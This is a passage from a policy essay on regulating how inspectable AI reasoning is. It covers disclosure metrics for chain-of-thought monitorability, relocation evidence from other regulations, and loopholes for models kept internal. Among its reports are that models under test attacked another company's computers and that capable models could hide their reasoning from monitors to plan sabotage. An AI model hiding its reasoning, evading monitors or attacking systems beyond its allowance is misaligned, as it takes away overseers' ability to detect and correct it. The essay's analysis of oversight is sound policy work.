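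A report like this would have answered several of the questions about Astra. If OpenAI had disclosed that Astra was, say, 1.5 times as deep as a named open model and could readily run at no more than twice that depth, outsiders could have judged Greenblatt's worry without learning how Astra worked.

Measuring depth would still give no information about what a model writes, so Davies and Bearman propose a wider set of measures. They started with 21 candidates, scored each on how informative and practical it was, and chose five.

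| What developers would report | What it would show | What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report now |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, with relevant facts about the architecture | Whether the model still has to reason in text | Partial disclosures from all three |
| A readability score from 0 to 4 | Whether a person can follow the text | Google DeepMind uses this kind of score; the others measure readability differently |
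| Results from several tests of faithfulness | Whether the text matches how the model reached its answer | None of them reports a full set |
| The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Whether monitoring works | All three, on different tests |
| How much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning | Whether the reasoning is worth preserving | All three, in different forms |

On the last measure, reading Astra's reasoning added less than reading Sol's, because Astra did worse than Sol when monitors saw only its reasoning and better when they saw only its actions. Part of that is good news, because in some tests Astra's final answers revealed more about what had influenced them. A single figure for the value of reasoning would combine this improvement with the loss of information in the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman ask for both components, broken down by type of threat.

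Each item on their list is already reported in some form by at least one major developer, which suggests that a law requiring all five would be practical. Outside access may be the hardest to obtain, but several developers shared raw reasoning from internal models with METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, for a pilot study in early 2026.

A legal duty to report would also make honesty less of a disadvantage. After OpenAI published Astra's results, it faced a wave of criticism, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for an assessment of the risks. A company that had not run such tests, or had not published the results, would have avoided much of this. As long as reporting is voluntary, the developers that measure monitorability most carefully expose themselves to the most criticism.

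Europe could collect some of this without a new law. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice already file a report with a high-level description of each model's architecture. That description might say only that the model is a transformer, which would be true of both 32-layer designs at the extremes of the table, with depths of 5,504 and 2,752,000. The AI Office could tell them apart if it asked companies to include an approximate depth. But companies file the report when they put a model on the European market, so the report wouldn't cover a prototype they had no plans to sell.

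## Whether strict rules move development elsewhere

A developer that doesn't want to make its model inspectable may be able to avoid the rule by training the model in another country, keeping it for its own staff, or building it for an exempt purpose such as scientific research or defence. Or it could stay under the rule and lose business to firms the law treats more lightly, such as start-ups below a size threshold. These outcomes affect safety differently, though critics often describe them all as driving innovation away. A model that moves abroad may still face a foreign regulator, while a model kept for internal use stays where it is but fewer people can examine it.

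Nobody has measured how much relocation an inspectability mandate causes. Economists have measured relocation under other strict rules, but each of those rules imposed many duties at once. Their estimates show how firms respond to a costly rule, but can't isolate the effect an inspectability requirement would have on its own.

### Mortgages that moved to lenders with fewer rules

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks. Many of those rules don't apply to nonbank lenders, which take no deposits, and the nonbanks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of this growth was due to regulation.

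Buchak and colleagues used the fact that new burdens fell harder on some banks than on others. These burdens were higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Banks cut lending most where the burdens were heaviest, as expected if regulation mattered, and nonbanks filled part of the gap. In an early version of the analysis, the nonbank share grew 6.5 percentage points more in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in a county with none. The difference fell to about 2.3 points after accounting for big banks' earlier share of the local market.

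They then modeled the whole market and attributed roughly 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology, mainly online lending. The shift was largest among riskier borrowers. Chicago Booth Review's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* (2017) reports that nonbanks' share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves people with weaker credit, rose from 20% to 75%.

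The duty to explain decisions was not one of the four burdens, and it gave nobody a reason to switch because it covers banks and nonbanks alike. But the shift may still have made pricing harder to understand. In the early analysis, the facts in the loan file accounted for about 65% of the variation in interest rates at ordinary nonbanks but only 48% at online ones, which suggests that online lenders were using other data or other models.

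A nonbank could take over a bank's customers fairly easily because it could borrow money, make a loan and sell it, but few small firms could take over the training of a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The closest AI equivalent of a nonbank lender is probably a start-up with a lot of investment but little revenue, because the heavier duties in the three state laws depend on a developer's revenue.

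### Start-ups and apps after the GDPR

The GDPR seems to have reduced investment in European technology companies, at least at first. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study in which Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data. It was largest in the first six months, and only some of it lasted through the next six.

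A comparison like this can exaggerate Europe's loss if some of the money went to the United States. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and investors moved 10 of them from Europe to the United States. Europe would have lost 10% of its deals, but its remaining 90 would be 18% below America's 110. Jia and his co-authors found a similar gap between the EU and the rest of the world, though, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result.

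Some foreign investors pulled back. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that rely heavily on data with those that rely on it less, in Europe and America, before and after the law. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the more data-reliant European industries, relative to the others.

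The GDPR covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters. A likelier explanation is that start-ups usually begin with customers at home, so a European founder had to comply from the first day, while an American founder could wait until the company expanded into the EU.

The evidence on apps is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2%. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's own removal of outdated and poor-quality apps. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps on one day in March 2018,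 almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had been removing old apps all along, had no comparable drop.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, which let them ask about motives. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it missed any who had given up entirely.

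These apps closed rather than relocated, so their loss is a harm of the law but not evidence that development moved elsewhere. It is also a poor measure of how much a duty to explain burdens developers, because the GDPR covers consent, security, deletion and much else, and most apps don't make the kind of automated decision that triggers its strictest duties to explain.

### Medical devices that launch in America first

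The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, produced the clearest change in where companies launch their products. It requires more clinical evidence and more monitoring after sale than the older rules. In spring 2024, the trade association MedTech Europe asked manufacturers where they had preferred to seek first approval before the regulation, and where they preferred to seek it afterward. *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports that the share of large device makers choosing the EU fell from 72% to 39%, while the share choosing the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Among smaller firms, the EU's share fell from 77% to 58%.

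Research moved much less. Of the large firms, 39% had raised their research budgets and 18% had cut them, although nearly half reported fewer projects to develop new devices. MedTech Europe says it is uncertain whether the extra money will lead to new products.

Another survey, in 2025, covered 245 manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. According to The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe’s MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*, about four in ten no longer introduced new products in the EU, and more than half of these companies launched them in the United States instead. Most kept their research in Europe, though 53% said the EU rules had led them to do less of it. About a third planned to move some or all of their production out of the EU, but they also blamed energy prices and a shortage of skilled workers.

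Trade associations that want lighter rules ran both surveys, and manufacturers chose whether to answer. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) concludes that the evidence consistently points to launches leaving the EU but gives only an imprecise measure of the size of the effect.

*The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* notes that many firms used to launch in Europe first because approval was faster and required less clinical data. About 42% of the makers of high-risk devices in that study now planned to launch elsewhere first. If a firm switches to the United States, European patients wait longer for its device, but American patients don't get an unchecked one, because the firm still has to satisfy the FDA. The European rules didn't require anyone to understand how a device reaches its results, so the surveys can't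 show whether such a requirement would have had the same effect.

### Moving sales and moving development

The device makers moved their launches but kept most of their research at home, which makes sense because the regulation applies to devices sold in the EU, wherever a firm designs them. Moving its laboratory abroad lets a company avoid a rule that covers only work done inside the country, but not a rule about what it sells there.

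Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year in profit from sales in one country. Making its models inspectable would cost $1 billion a year, and training them abroad would cost an extra $0.4 billion.

| What the rule covers | Comply | Train abroad, keep selling | Stop selling, keep training | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models sold in the country | 1 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 3 | Comply |
| Models trained in the country | 1 | 0.4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Train abroad |

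A rule on sales works only if the developer earns more from the market than it would pay to comply. If the developer made just $0.5 billion there, it would stop selling rather than pay $1 billion to comply. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Meta gave up some European users but didn't have to move its researchers.

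The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend mostly on where a model is offered. They apply to a developer that puts a model on the European market even if all its staff and computers are in California. New York's law covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a developer that trained its models in Texas and sold them in New York would still have to comply.

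Lawmakers could write an architecture rule the same way, by banning the sale of any model above a given opaque serial depth, wherever the developer trained it. That would remove the reason to train abroad. But a developer could still sell a compliant model and keep a deeper one for its own use.

### Models that never leave the developer

European and Californian law both cover some models that only the developer's own staff use, but Kwon and Casper show that the coverage differs.

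The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models probably apply to a developer whose European staff use an in-house coding agent, although those duties begin only when a developer places a model on the market. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying the system for the developer's own use. If only staff in California use the agent, the developer has a good argument that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

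Even when the Act applies, the AI Office may learn little about the model. Developers don't have to file the code of practice's detailed reports for models they keep in-house, so Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the company's general safety framework, plus reports of any serious incidents.

California addresses internal use more directly. A large developer must review its risk assessment before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and must send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. The summary doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and the law includes no way for the state to check it.

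A quarterly summary can also miss gradual changes. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, when its reasoning is easy to follow, and then trains it a little more each day. By March the model may write down almost none of its reasoning. Each day's change was small, and the company sets the criteria for when a change is big enough to disclose. The first sign might be a sentence in the next summary or a report from an employee. California protects some employees who report safety risks, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

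The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would give developers a stronger reason to keep models in-house. Developers would have to hand over code and other material for evaluation when the government asked, and could not deploy a model if they failed to comply. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that refused could still use its model internally.

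A developer that keeps a model internal gives up any sales it would have made, but the model's usefulness within the company offsets some of that loss. In the earlier example, real compliance cost the firm 8 units and leaving the rule's scope cost 12, mostly in lost sales. If secretly using the model to speed up its own research were worth 5 units to the firm, leaving would cost only 7. With enforcement strong enough to deter faking, the firm would then keep the model internal instead of complying.

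### What Anthropic and OpenAI already keep inside

Developers hold back strong models even without an inspectability mandate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, data generation and agentic tasks. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and had no current plans to release this one.

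By November, developers were holding models back partly out of fear that they were unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, offer narrower products to a limited group of customers, or stop training more powerful models.

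Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the first point, since the OpenAI models involved were still being tested when they attacked another company's computers. Keeping a model in-house prevents the public from misusing it, but does much less to prevent the model from causing harm itself. If the model can also hide its reasoning, the company's monitors would have less to read, and they may be the only people able to notice a problem.

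The effect of a mandate is hard to predict and depends partly on whether it covers models that are never released. A company that already plans to keep its strongest models for internal use loses no sales if a rule forbids their release, so a rule that covered only released models would have little influence on how it designed them. A rule that also covered internal use would apply to the models the company's staff worry about most.

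### Research and defence

The AI Act's exemption for scientific research would cover a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover a model that helps a company develop its next commercial product, although the company could describe work on either model as research.

One suggestion is to base a rule on what a system does, such as whether a company relies on its work or lets it change important code, rather than on what the company calls it. Regulators would still need the company to report those facts honestly. A limit on the computing used to run an unreviewed model would be easier to check, but it might restrict a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly.

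The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could reserve an opaque design for military and security customers, but more often it would probably adapt the model it already sells, because training a separate frontier model for one customer is expensive. The exemption would then make little difference to the design.

A developer with stricter limits can quickly lose a government contract to a rival in the same country. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's safety limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The dispute wasn't about inspectability, however, and OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

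### Developers outside the rule, and what keeps the others in place

Developers subject to a national rule may also lose their lead over foreign rivals. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading American models. An American or European rule on sales could cover companies that offer these models as a service, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from using them or retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

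How much of their lead the top developers would lose under a rule depends on what it forbids. Suppose their effective computing power, which counts improvements in both hardware and methods, grows fourfold each year. Looping saves an estimated 7% to 18% of the computing used in training, so giving it up would mean a one-time setback of about three to seven weeks. A developer six months ahead would still be more than four months ahead. If latent reasoning turned out to work well at large scale, giving it up could set developers back much further, and the same developer might lose its lead altogether.

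By Redwood Research's count, all current Chinese open models would pass the generous depth limit discussed earlier, and anyone can check this because their developers publish the architectures. An American developer therefore wouldn't start at a disadvantage under that limit, though a Chinese developer could later adopt a deeper design that the American one wasn't allowed to use.

Frontier developers also have strong ties to the countries they work in. Their researchers have homes and families there. Their investors and largest customers are often there too, and a company that supplies classified networks can't easily become a foreign one. Developers need very large data centres, which take years to build and depend on local electricity supplies. The United States also restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips.

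These ties make a whole company harder to move than a single training run. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi while keeping its headquarters in San Francisco. It wasn't trying to escape a safety rule, but the project shows that a developer can add computing capacity abroad without moving its researchers. Moving training between American states is easier still. A rule that applied only to training inside California would therefore be much easier to avoid than one that applied to every model sold there.

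### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes closing several of these routes by regulating the developer as a company. Dean Ball, who doubts that anyone will fully explain neural networks, wrote the paper with the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. It would hold the company responsible for its risky activities as a whole, including how it trains and tests models, guards its secrets and uses models internally.

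They think thresholds based on a single model are unreliable. The amount of computing used in training was once a fair guide to a model's capability, but OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company can also stay under a threshold by leaving some computing out of its count, such as failed training runs or the computing it used to generate training data. Annual spending changes more slowly and is easier for a regulator to track.

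A threshold based on dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people, would also give developers a reason not to look for that behaviour, because finding it would bring their model under the law. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the law would already apply, so developers would gain less by not looking.

The approach is well suited to internal use. A covered company might have to report regularly whether any model it was training, storing or using had developed dangerous new tendencies. Nobody would need to decide when a model had been "deployed" or when a modified model became a new one. The existing state laws partly follow this approach by combining a threshold for models with heavier duties for companies above a certain revenue.

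Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies should have to do. Their framework could include anything from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, so lawmakers could use it for an inspectability mandate, though it doesn't itself require inspectability. The framework also doesn't settle which country's law applies. An American regulator would still be unable to regulate a foreign company that spent $5 billion a year and sold nothing in the United States.

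A company might try to avoid the threshold by splitting itself up, for example by dividing $1.6 billion of annual spending between two subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. American courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. Such an attempt would also be easy to spot because only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

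Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that a rule for big companies misses dangerous models from small ones. If developers well behind the frontier could build models that help people make biological weapons, regulating a few giants wouldn't be enough. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

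The objection is weaker for hidden reasoning than for biological weapons. A criminal needs only a model good enough to help make a weapon, but a model must be very capable to plan sophisticated sabotage and hide it from its developer. The companies that spend the most will probably build such a model first, so a spending threshold would initially cover it. But developers that spend less might catch up within months, and lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold or accept that it would not cover some of these models.
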